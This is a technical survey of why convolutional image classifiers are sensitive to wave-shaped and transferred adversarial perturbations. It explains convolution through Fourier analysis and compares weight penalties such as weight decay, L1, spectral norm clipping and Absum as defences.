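# Regularising convolutional networks against low-frequency and transferred adversarial perturbations

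## Convolution, image frequencies, attacks and weight penalties

A convolutional neural network is an image-recognition program whose layers pass small grids of learned numbers, called filters, over their input. Such networks classify ordinary photographs well but often fail on photographs that someone has deliberately altered. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, can be so slight that people barely notice it. Some perturbations are plain waves that each work on many images. Others come from an attacker who had no access to the network and computed them on a different one. A regulariser is a penalty or constraint that developers add to training to limit what a network can learn. Researchers have tried several against both weaknesses, mostly on the filter weights. Most require little extra computation, but it is less clear how much they help and how much they reduce accuracy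 on ordinary images.

### Convolution layers

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes a convolution as a small grid of weights, or filter, sliding across a larger grid of numbers. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value underneath it and adds the products to get one output value. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights and applies the same nine everywhere in the image. The stride is the distance the filter moves at each step, so a stride of 2 keeps every second output.

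A colour image consists of three grids, or channels, for red, green and blue, and layers deeper in a network commonly have dozens or hundreds. Each output channel has a separate filter for each input channel, and the layer adds up what those filters produce. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, write the whole operation as

$$Y_{c,r,s} = \sum_{d}\sum_{p}\sum_{q} X_{d,\,r+p,\,s+q}\;K_{p,q,c,d}$$

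where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the output, $d$ and $c$ the input and output channels, $(r,s)$ the position in the image and $(p,q)$ the position within the filter. With 64 channels in and 64 out, a layer of 3 by 3 filters holds 4,096 filters and 36,864 weights. Some writers use "filter" for the whole stack that feeds one output channel. Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, who compared several weight penalties side by side, penalise each of the 4,096 small grids separately.

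At the image border, part of the filter extends past the edge. Practical layers either skip those positions or surround the image with zeros. Skipping shrinks the image at each layer. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5 by 5 filters reduce a 240 by 240 image to 200 by 200, discarding 30% of it. Mathematical work usually assumes instead that the filter wraps around, leaving the image on the right and re-entering on the left. Sedghi and colleagues make this assumption and treat it as an approximation to real layers.

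After a convolution most networks apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max(x, 0)$. It keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so a convolution that directly follows a ReLU never receives a negative input. Batch normalisation usually sits between the two. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

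Here $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of a channel over all positions of all images in the current training batch, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. After training, $\mu$ and $s^2$ stay fixed, which reduces the step to one multiplication and one addition. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, note that a trained network's normalisation can therefore be folded into the preceding convolution by rescaling its weights. Normalisation complicates any penalty on weights, because if training halves every weight that feeds a channel, the channel's standard deviation halves too and the normalised output hardly changes.

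### Images as sums of waves

One channel of a 32 by 32 image is a list of 1,024 pixel values. It can also be written as a sum of waves, and the discrete Fourier transform converts the pixel values into 1,024 wave coefficients without losing information. Each wave has two frequencies, which count its full cycles down and across the image. Zero cycles in both directions gives uniform brightness. A wave with one cycle takes all 32 pixels to go from light to dark and back, which looks like soft shading. Eight cycles, a middle frequency, give stripes that repeat every four pixels. Sixteen cycles is the highest frequency, with neighbouring pixels alternating between light and dark. The transform also has coefficients numbered 17 to 31, but these mirror the others because the pixel values are real numbers. The coefficient at $(i,j)$ determines the one at $(32-i,\,32-j)$, and a visible wave uses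 both.

There is no agreed cutoff between low and high frequencies. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, separates them with a circle around zero frequency and tries radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16. It mainly uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. A network trained only on frequencies inside radius 4 still classified 61.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, and one trained on those inside radius 16 classified 77.1% correctly. Training only on frequencies outside the circle gave 20.0% at radius 4 and between 9% and 13% at the larger radii, where guessing gives 10%. Most of the information that identifies a class is therefore in the low frequencies, but networks with ordinary training also use the high ones. The paper shows eight selected photographs that a network classifies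 correctly from the high-frequency part alone, which people can barely see, but misclassifies from the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses "high" and "low" frequency relative to natural images, whose content is concentrated at low frequencies, so even noise with equal strength at every frequency counts as high-frequency.

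A convolution, leaving borders aside, changes the strength of a wave and shifts it sideways, but does not turn it into a wave of another frequency. The factor by which the strength changes is the filter's frequency response:

$$|H(u,v)| = \Big|\sum_{p,q} k_{p,q}\,e^{2\pi i(up+vq)/32}\Big|$$

At zero frequency every exponential equals 1, so the size of the response is the absolute value of the sum of the weights. A one-row filter with weights −1, 2, −1 has a sum of 0, so it removes uniform brightness. It reduces a horizontal wave with one cycle to about 0.04 of its original strength, doubles one with eight cycles, and quadruples one with sixteen. A 3 by 3 averaging filter, with nine weights of 1/9, leaves uniform brightness unchanged and reduces sixteen-cycle stripes to a third of their original strength.

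### Budgets and attackers

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by at most 8. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 of the full range, about 77/255, on MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits. They also point out an upper limit on the budget, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

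Other studies limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is not directly comparable with a limit on the change to each colour value. Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with wave-shaped perturbations of Euclidean length 4. Even when spread over all 3,072 colour values of an image, a perturbation of that length typically changes each value by about 18/255, whereas a limit of 8/255 per value allows a length of at most 1.74.

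Attackers also differ in what they know, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on this basis. A white-box attacker has the target's architecture, weights and gradients. A query attacker can only submit images and read the output, which may be a score for every class or just the winning label. According to Yin and colleagues, finding a small perturbation this way takes thousands of queries. A transfer attacker has full access to another network, the surrogate, and computes a perturbation on it to use against the target, without interacting with the target beforehand.

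A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes a network's answer on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that such patterns exist and carry over well to other networks. An attacker can compute one with full access to the network or search for one using queries. Tsuzuku and Sato's single Fourier attack adds the same wave to every image and needs only predicted labels to choose the wave's frequency.

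An attack's success rate on the surrogate poorly predicts its success rate on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using many small gradient steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and fooled it on 99.6% of their images. The same altered images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, 7.5% of the time. An attack with one large step fooled the ResNet-50 less often, on 49.2% of images, but fooled VGG-16 more often, on 54.6%.

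The measures also differ. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The fool ratio of Tsuzuku and Sato counts every changed prediction, including those that were already wrong. A transfer rate is the share of attacks that also fool the target network, among images that both networks classify correctly and whose attack fools the surrogate. Any of these can mislead if reported without clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. For example, about a fifth of the images in SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, show a 1. A network that always predicts 1 therefore has a robust accuracy of about 20% against any attack, which is sometimes higher than that of a properly trained network. Kanai and colleagues found such networks and excluded them from their tables.

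### PGD and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual white-box attack. It starts from a random point within the budget, computes how the network's loss would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trims whatever exceeds the budget. Then it repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

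Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the true label, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the trimming. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, but conceded that there may be isolated points with higher loss that such attacks don't find.

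Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. The developer looks for weights that do well on the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Each step of adversarial training runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, so every batch needed seven extra forward and backward passes. Their wide ResNet reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

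### Penalties on weights

Weight decay, in the sense of an L2 penalty, adds the sum of squared weights to the training loss, and the L1 penalty adds the sum of absolute weights:

$$\lambda\sum_j k_j^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\sum_j |k_j|$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling a weight quadruples its L2 penalty but doubles its L1 penalty, and L1 tends to leave many weights at exactly zero.

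"Weight decay" originally meant shrinking every weight by a fixed fraction at each training step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves that this is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain stochastic gradient descent, once $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate. The equivalence does not hold with momentum or with the Adam optimiser, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates. Kanai and colleagues trained with momentum, use the two terms interchangeably and write the penalty as a sum of squares.

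The spectral norm belongs to a whole layer. Any convolution layer is equivalent to multiplication by some large matrix $A$, and its spectral norm is

$$\sigma(A) = \max_{\|x\|_2=1}\|Ax\|_2$$

which is the largest singular value of $A$. A value of 3 means that some input pattern comes out three times as long, in the Euclidean sense, and that no pattern grows more. Spectral norm clipping caps this value. For 64 channels on a 32 by 32 input, $A$ has 65,536 rows and as many columns, so earlier work often took the largest singular value of a much smaller matrix made by rearranging the filter weights. Sedghi and colleagues found that the substitute is often quite different from the true norm. Absum, the penalty that Kanai and colleagues proposed, acts on the absolute value of each filter's sum.

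### Low-frequency robustness and transfer robustness

Robustness to low-frequency perturbations and robustness to transferred perturbations are different properties, though they are easily confused. A transferred perturbation is one the attacker computed on a surrogate model, and it can contain any frequencies. An attacker can also write down a low-frequency perturbation, such as a smooth wave, without using a surrogate.

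Adversarial training can evidently protect a network against transferred attacks while making it less accurate under low-frequency noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64.2% accuracy against PGD attacks transferred from an independently trained copy. When the surrogate had received only ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the clean figure. Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, and their adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as one with ordinary training. These results come from different networks in different papers, and random noise is not an optimised attack.

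Likewise, the weight penalty that works best against one perturbation can do worse than no penalty against another. On SVHN, Absum had the highest average accuracy against single waves of the four regularisers that Kanai and colleagues compared, at 93.3%. Against transferred PGD at 4/255 it scored 49.1%, while a network with no regulariser scored 54.4%, better than all four. The 93.3% is an average over waves of every frequency, so it does not separately measure low-frequency robustness.

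*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that restricting a gradient attack to low frequencies made it transfer much better to defended networks, at least when any wrong label counted as success.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof can identify the patterns that a stack of convolutions amplifies most, though Tsuzuku and Sato warn that their linear approximation may not hold well in deep networks. A successful attack shows a weakness in the networks attacked, but a failed attack proves little because a better one may exist. Measuring a penalty's effect requires training the same network with and without it, preferably several times and on several datasets. Kanai and colleagues ran each setting once. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that a CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low- and high-frequency noise, while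 an SVHN network was sensitive mainly to low-frequency noise. Transfer results are specific to the surrogate and attack used, and Wang, Ge and colleagues found that some published attacks do not beat older baselines under equal conditions. Runtime depends heavily on the code. Sedghi and colleagues computed the same singular values far faster in TensorFlow than in NumPy, which Kanai and colleagues used when they timed spectral norm clipping.

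## Why theory expects convolutional networks to be sensitive to single waves

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that adversarial examples arise because modern networks behave much like linear classifiers. On this account, damaging perturbations line up with the weights, and different networks learn similar functions, so a perturbation that harms one often harms another. Tsuzuku and Sato combined this hypothesis with a theorem about convolution to work out what it would mean for convolutional networks. A linear operation usually amplifies some input patterns more than others, and convolution with wrap-around borders amplifies single waves the most.

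### Convolution as multiplication by a matrix

Start with a row of four pixels and a filter with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first output is $ax_0+bx_1+cx_2$. With wrap-around, the third is $ax_2+bx_3+cx_0$. As a matrix, the whole operation is

$$\begin{bmatrix} a&b&c&0\\ 0&a&b&c\\ c&0&a&b\\ b&c&0&a\end{bmatrix}$$

In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

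A 32 by 32 image works the same way in two directions. List its 1,024 pixels row after row, and convolution with a 3 by 3 filter becomes multiplication by

$$A=\begin{bmatrix} C_0&C_1&C_2&0&\cdots&0\\ 0&C_0&C_1&C_2&\cdots&0\\ \vdots&&&&\ddots&\vdots\\ C_1&C_2&0&0&\cdots&C_0\end{bmatrix}$$

where each $C_p$ is itself a 32 by 32 circulant matrix, built from row $p$ of the filter and padded with zeros. Because the blocks are circulant and their arrangement is too, mathematicians call $A$ doubly block circulant. It has more than a million entries, and nine weights determine them all.

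### Why its singular vectors are waves

Feed in a wave with $u$ cycles down the image and $v$ across. In complex notation its value at row $r$ and column $s$ is $\omega^{ur+vs}$, with $\omega=e^{2\pi i/32}$. The output at that position is

$$\sum_{p,q}k_{p,q}\,\omega^{u(r+p)+v(s+q)}=\Big(\sum_{p,q}k_{p,q}\,\omega^{up+vq}\Big)\,\omega^{ur+vs}$$

The bracket does not depend on position, so the output is the same wave multiplied by one complex number, $H(u,v)$. The magnitude of $H(u,v)$ is the frequency response, and its angle determines how far the wave shifts. With wrap-around, this is exact even at the borders, because a wave that completes whole cycles continues smoothly from one edge to the opposite one.

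The 1,024 waves that make up an image are at right angles to one another. Scale each to length 1 and let $c_{u,v}$ be the amount of each wave in a perturbation $\delta$. Then

$$\|A\delta\|^2=\sum_{u,v}|H(u,v)|^2\,|c_{u,v}|^2$$

The waves are singular vectors of $A$, and the magnitudes of the frequency response are its singular values, as Sedghi and colleagues proved for the one-channel case. An attacker limited to a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length therefore gets the largest output by putting all of it into the frequency with the largest $|H|$. Visible stripes combine a complex wave with its mirror image. Because the filter weights are real, both waves have the same $|H|$, and the stripes are amplified by that same factor.

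### Two filters worked through

Take the 3 by 3 averaging filter again, and the Laplacian, with 4 in the centre, −1 at the four adjacent positions and 0 in the corners. With $\alpha=2\pi u/32$ and $\beta=2\pi v/32$, and measuring from the centre of the filter, their responses are

$$H_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac19(1+2\cos\alpha)(1+2\cos\beta),\qquad H_{\text{Lap}}=4-2\cos\alpha-2\cos\beta$$

| Cycles down, across | Pattern | Averaging filter | Laplacian |
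|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | uniform brightness | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | soft shading | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0, 8 | stripes repeating every four pixels | 0.33 | 2 |
| 8, 8 | diagonal stripes | 0.11 | 4 |
| 0, 16 | one-pixel stripes | 0.33 | 4 |
| 16, 16 | one-pixel checkerboard | 0.11 | 8 |

A checkerboard pattern that changes each pixel by 10/255 changes the Laplacian filter's output by 80/255 and the averaging filter's output by about 1/255. A uniform shift of 10/255 passes through the averaging filter unchanged, but the Laplacian removes it. The theorem shows that the worst pattern is a wave, but which wave depends on the weights, so the theorem alone does not imply that low frequencies are dangerous.

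### Why small filters respond alike to nearby frequencies

Nine weights determine all 1,024 responses of a 3 by 3 filter, so the responses cannot vary independently. Adding one cycle across the image rotates the contribution of each weight in the outer columns by 360/32, or about 11 degrees, and leaves the central column unchanged, so the sum can only change gradually. For example, the Laplacian's response to the checkerboard is 8, and with fifteen cycles instead of sixteen in one direction it is still 7.96. A filter as large as the image could respond to a single frequency and not to its neighbours. The 2020 paper *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* relates this to the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter confined to a small area cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies.

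Tsuzuku and Sato checked the effect by training 3 by 3 convolution layers to produce the largest possible output for one chosen wave, for example eight cycles in each direction. When they fed in all the other waves, the layers also responded strongly to those of similar frequency. This helps an attacker searching for a damaging frequency, because a nearby frequency works almost as well and helps locate the best one. However, the argument covers a single layer, and ten stacked 3 by 3 layers without activations amount to one 21 by 21 filter, which can be much more selective.

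### From one filter to a network

With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single number. The entry in row $c$ and column $d$ is the response of the filter from input channel $d$ to output channel $c$. A layer with 64 channels in and out on a 32 by 32 grid has 1,024 of these 64 by 64 matrices, and Sedghi and colleagues prove that the layer's 65,536 singular values are the singular values of all these matrices. The most amplified input still has a single frequency, but the wave can have a different strength and sideways shift in each channel. The single Fourier attack adds the same wave to red, green and blue, so it tests only one of these combinations, which is not necessarily the worst.

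Tsuzuku and Sato extend the result to larger parts of a network in a series of propositions, all of which leave out activation functions.

Each layer handles every frequency separately, so a stack of layers does too, and its matrix at a given frequency is the product of the layers' matrices. With one channel, the responses simply multiply. A wave with response 1.2 in each of ten layers grows about sixfold, while one with response 0.8 shrinks to about a tenth, so depth can turn small differences in response into large ones. The worst wave for a stack need not be the worst for any layer in it. If the Laplacian follows the averaging filter, the pair's response is 0 to uniform brightness, the averaging filter's worst wave, and 0.89 to the checkerboard, the Laplacian's worst wave. The pair responds most to one-pixel stripes, with a response of 1.33.

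**Skip connections.** Many networks add a block's input to its output. This adds the identity to the matrix, which leaves the waves as singular vectors but changes their amplification. A skip connection around the Laplacian raises its response to uniform brightness from 0 to 1, and its response to the checkerboard from 8 to 9. A uniform shift can therefore pass along the skip path even when the filter's weights sum to zero.

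**Batch normalisation.** In a trained network, batch normalisation folds into the preceding convolution, where it only rescales the rows of the small matrices. The constant it adds is the same for the clean and the altered image, so it does not affect the difference between them.

A convolution with a stride $s$ greater than 1 makes some waves indistinguishable in its output. On a 32-pixel row with stride 2, for example, waves with 3 and 19 cycles take the same values at every second pixel. Waves merge when their frequencies differ by a multiple of $N/s$, where $N$ is the width of the input and a multiple of $s$. (The conference version of the paper gives the spacing as $s$, which the version with full proofs corrects.) The most amplified input is then a combination of up to $s^2$ waves, or four for stride 2. The same result covers average pooling, which replaces each small block of values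 with its mean, because it is a strided convolution with equal weights. A network that halves its resolution three times has a total stride of 8 and can merge 64 waves, so "a single wave" is a much less accurate description of the input it is most sensitive to.

### Where the exact result fails

Real networks apply a ReLU after most convolutions, and a ReLU mixes frequencies. For example, a wave of strength 1 might have four cycles across 32 pixels and start at a peak. The ReLU sets its negative half to zero, which leaves a uniform shift of 0.30, the four-cycle wave at strength 0.5, an eight-cycle wave at 0.25 and a trace at sixteen cycles.

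An attack adds the wave to an image. If the wave is too weak to push any value across zero, the ReLU acts as a fixed mask that passes some positions and blocks the others. The operation is then linear, as the hypothesis requires, but it is no longer a convolution, because the mask varies across positions and between images. A mask that passes a random half of the positions would halve the wave's amplitude and scatter as much energy over other frequencies as remains in the wave. Real masks depend on the image and are not random, but the example suggests why sensitivity to certain waves could survive several layers in weakened form. Tsuzuku and Sato likewise expect only that some waves will strongly disturb a network's internal values.

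A large internal disturbance also does not necessarily change the label. ResNets, for example, average each channel over all positions before the final classification. Every wave except the zero-frequency one averages to zero, so in a linear network with stride 1, wrap-around borders and this averaging step, striped patterns would not change the output. If the network also had the nonlinear steps that the propositions omit, stripes could affect the output only through those steps, for example when they turn part of a wave into a uniform shift.

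Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block, also mixes frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that this is why their attack fooled LeNet and DenseNet less often than other architectures. The explanation is doubtful, since standard VGG also has max-pooling layers, and the attack fooled it more often than LeNet or DenseNet on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

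Zero padding also breaks the result. The matrix is then doubly block Toeplitz, meaning that the weights still repeat along diagonals but no longer wrap around, and the Fourier decomposition does not hold (*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, 2023). *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) treats circular and zero padding separately, while *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) approximates the Toeplitz matrix with the wrap-around one.

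The approximation is better on larger grids. For a 3 by 3 filter, the two kinds of padding give different outputs only along the border. The border makes up 124 of the 1,024 positions on a 32 by 32 grid but 12 of the 16 on a 4 by 4 grid, a size that occurs deep inside CIFAR-10 networks. With zero padding, the averaging filter's largest singular value falls from 1 to 0.994 on the larger grid and to 0.76 on the smaller one. The pattern it amplifies most changes from uniform brightness to a single hump that fades towards the edges.

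The derivation fixes the perturbation's Euclidean length, whereas most attack studies limit the change to each pixel. A smooth wave reaches a per-pixel limit only at its peaks. A square-edged wave reaches it everywhere, and Tsuzuku and Sato found that it sometimes worked better.

To look for evidence that convolution itself is responsible, they also tested a fully connected network on the same datasets. Each unit in such a network has its own weight for every input value, so no circulant structure arises. In most cases this network was not especially weak at any frequency and resisted waves better than the convolutional networks did. This fits the theory, but the fully connected network had only two hidden layers of 1,000 units, so convolution was not the only difference. Kanai and colleagues, who designed Absum from this theory, accept that sensitivity to waves does not necessarily cause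 every weakness of convolutional networks.

### Random convolutional networks

More recent theory drops the linear hypothesis and studies networks with random, untrained weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that small adversarial perturbations exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth, without restricting how the number of channels changes between layers. The proof does not show how to find the perturbation, and the distance it guarantees is not the smallest possible.

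Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, improved on both points with the same Fourier decomposition that Tsuzuku and Sato use. Their network chooses between two classes by the sign of its output. They split the input space into one subspace per frequency, each with at most twice as many dimensions as there are channels. A convolution layer maps each subspace to the one with the same frequency, so they can bound the singular values one frequency at a time with standard results on random matrices. The bound at each frequency is unlikely enough to fail that, with probability at least 0.99, every singular value of a random layer lies between two constants, 0.05 and 30 in their proof.

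The upper bound leads to adversarial examples in a few steps. With high probability, the output on a given input is no larger than some constant $a$, and its gradient has length at least $C$. The bound on the singular values helps to show that the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Anyone who moves that far while following the gradient downhill therefore lowers a positive output by at least

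$$\frac{2C}{3}\cdot\frac{2a}{C}=\frac{4a}{3}$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. A slightly longer argument shows that a single gradient step is enough, with probability at least 0.95. The required distance does not grow with the input. An input with $N$ values, most of them well away from zero, has a length of order $\sqrt N$, so the perturbation is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt N$. Daniely and Mehalel note that this is essentially optimal, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order.

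The assumptions are restrictive. The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers and the depth is constant. For a grid with n positions, the number of channels must be between a fixed multiple of log n and n, and must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

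Ordinary image classifiers violate several of these conditions even before training. A first layer that goes from 3 colour channels to 64 widens too fast, and a late layer with 512 channels on a 4 by 4 grid has far more channels than positions. The proof's constants are also so large that, for a network with one convolution layer, it guarantees a successful step no longer than about 15,000, while a 32 by 32 colour image with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 55. The theorem therefore describes how vulnerability scales as inputs become very large, but gives no usable guarantee for CIFAR-10.

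It also concerns small perturbations in general, since the gradient step may contain any mixture of frequencies and the limits on the singular values are the same for every wave. If a random filter's weights are independent with mean zero and equal variance, its expected squared response is the same at all frequencies. Any consistent frequency bias in a layer's filters must therefore come from training. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* hypothesises that training with small filters favours high-frequency features over low-frequency ones. In its experiments, networks with larger filters and vision transformers showed much less of this bias but were still susceptible to attack.

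## What each weight penalty limits, in theory

A consistent frequency bias in a network's filters comes from training, and a penalty on the weights can change what training produces. The four that Kanai and colleagues compared act on different properties of a filter. For a single filter with $h$ by $h$ weights and wrap-around borders, the properties are related by a chain of inequalities:

$$\Big|\sum k\Big| \;\le\; \sigma(A) \;\le\; \sum |k| \;\le\; h\sqrt{\sum k^2}$$

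Absum penalises $|\sum k|$, spectral norm clipping caps $\sigma(A)$, L1 penalises $\sum|k|$, and weight decay penalises $\sum k^2$. The first inequality holds because $|\sum k|$ is the size of the response at zero frequency, while $\sigma(A)$ is the largest response at any frequency. The second holds because each weight contributes a complex number of magnitude $|k|$ to the response, and the magnitude of a sum is at most the sum of the magnitudes. The last is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

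The averaging filter and the Laplacian show how far apart the quantities can be. Here they are on a 32 by 32 input:

| Quantity | Limited by | Averaging filter | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | weight decay | 0.11 | 20 |
| Frobenius norm of $A$ | weight decay | 10.7 | 143 |
| Sum of absolute weights | L1 | 1 | 8 |
| Largest singular value | spectral norm clipping | 1 | 8 |
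| Absolute value of the sum | Absum | 1 | 0 |

The Laplacian amplifies a checkerboard eightfold, yet its Absum penalty is zero. Absum therefore puts no limit on the response to waves in general.

### Weight decay and the average response

Kanai and colleagues relate weight decay to the whole layer through the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. Each of the $n^2$ rows of $A$ contains every filter weight once, so

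$$\sigma(A)\le\|A\|_F = n\sqrt{\sum k^2}$$

Shrinking the weights lowers this upper bound, but the bound is far above the true value. For the averaging filter, the bound is 10.7, while $\sigma(A)$ is 1. On a 224 by 224 image, the bound rises to about 75, although the filter and its largest response are unchanged.

The gap arises because the squared Frobenius norm adds up the squares of all the singular values, which here are the responses to all the waves. Dividing by their number gives

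$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{u,v}|H(u,v)|^2=\sum k^2$$

Weight decay thus penalises the mean squared response, with every frequency counting equally. The Laplacian's root-mean-square response is 4.47 and its peak is 8.

For small filters, the factor $n$ makes weight decay look worse than it is. In a 3 by 3 filter, the peak response is at least the root-mean-square response and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, at most three times as high. Both extremes occur. A filter with one weight of 1 and eight zeros responds to every wave with strength 1, while one with nine weights of 1/3 responds to uniform brightness with strength 3. Both have a sum of squares of 1, so weight decay penalises them equally. In a layer with 64 channels in and out, the largest singular value can vary over a 24-fold range, from 1/8 to 3 times the square root of the layer's total sum of squares.

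In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin (2018) argue for weight decay without using matrix norms. They start from a linear classifier, whose output for an image is the image's distance from the class boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. When the weight vector is long, the usual losses penalise almost only misclassified images. When it is short, the loss for every image rises nearly in proportion to its distance on the wrong side of the boundary and falls with distance on the right side, so training pushes the boundary away from the data. They conclude that strong weight decay works as a simple form of adversarial training.

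Tanay and Griffin tested weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using MNIST. With a decay coefficient of 0.1, the network had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% at 0.0001, and their attack needed larger perturbations to fool it. Its filters were also smoother. Smoother filters respond relatively more to low frequencies, so a network that resists an ordinary gradient attack may still be vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear.

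### L1 and the per-pixel budget

For a per-pixel budget, the matching measure of a layer is the induced infinity norm, the largest output value that any input with values between −1 and 1 can produce:

$$\|A\|_\infty=\max_{\|x\|_\infty=1}\|Ax\|_\infty=\sum|k|$$

An attacker gets the largest output from a filter by setting each input value under it to +1 where the weight is positive and −1 where it is negative. For the Laplacian, this means +1 in the centre and −1 at the four neighbours. The Laplacian's absolute weights sum to 8, so an attack that changes each input by at most 10/255 can change no output by more than 80/255. None of the other three quantities gives such a simple guarantee when the attack is limited per pixel.

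The sum of absolute weights is also an upper bound on the response to every wave. For both filters in the table, it equals the true maximum because some wave matches the signs of all the weights. Often no wave does, and the maximum is then smaller than the sum. For example, a one-row filter with weights 1, 1, −1 has an absolute sum of 3, but its strongest response, to a wave with eight cycles, is 2.24.

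In a layer with several channels, the L1 penalty tracks the infinity norm less closely. The norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one output channel, whereas the penalty adds these sums over all output channels. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking weights in other output channels without lowering the norm.

### Capping the largest singular value

Spectral norm clipping directly limits the largest response, at whatever frequency it occurs. Sedghi and colleagues compute all the singular values of a layer, reduce any that exceed the cap to the cap, and transform back to filter weights. The new filter is generally as large as the image, so they keep the original $h$ by $h$ positions and discard the rest. Discarding weights changes the responses again, so the cap is approximate.

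For example, clipping the Laplacian to 4 on a 32 by 32 grid changes its centre weight from 4 to 3.19, its four neighbours from −1 to −0.5, and its corners from 0 to −0.27. The response to the checkerboard drops from 8 to 4.11, but the response to one-pixel stripes rises from exactly 4 to 4.27. Clipping and Absum can also work against each other, because the clipped weights sum to about 0.11 instead of zero, which lets through some uniform brightness that the original filter removed.

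A simpler method divides every weight by the same number so that the largest singular value meets the cap. Halving the Laplacian brings its peak to 4, but it also halves the responses that were already below the cap. In *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) argue that this makes the layer behave very differently and can hinder training. Their method, FastClip, finds the most amplified input pattern by automatic differentiation, the procedure already used to train networks. It then adjusts the weights until that pattern's amplification equals the cap. It repeats this every 100 training steps for whichever pattern is then amplified most. Because FastClip runs the layer as it is, it needs no wrap-around assumption and works with zero padding and strides.

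Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also point out that a small filter cannot have an arbitrary set of singular values. A 1 by 1 filter multiplies every pixel by the same weight, so lowering its largest singular value lowers all of them. On a single row of pixels, at most two singular values can be unpaired and the rest come in equal pairs, because the filter scales a wave and its mirror image by the same amount. If a method chooses the singular values first, there may be no filter that has them.

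### From the infinity norm to Absum

Kanai and colleagues regard the infinity norm as too pessimistic. Its worst input contains negative values wherever the filter has negative weights, but a convolution that follows a ReLU receives none. They therefore drop the maximum over all inputs and evaluate the layer on one non-negative input, with every value equal to 1:

$$\|A\mathbf 1\|_\infty=\Big|\sum k\Big|$$

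This is the Absum penalty. They add it up over all the filters in the network and multiply it by $\lambda$.

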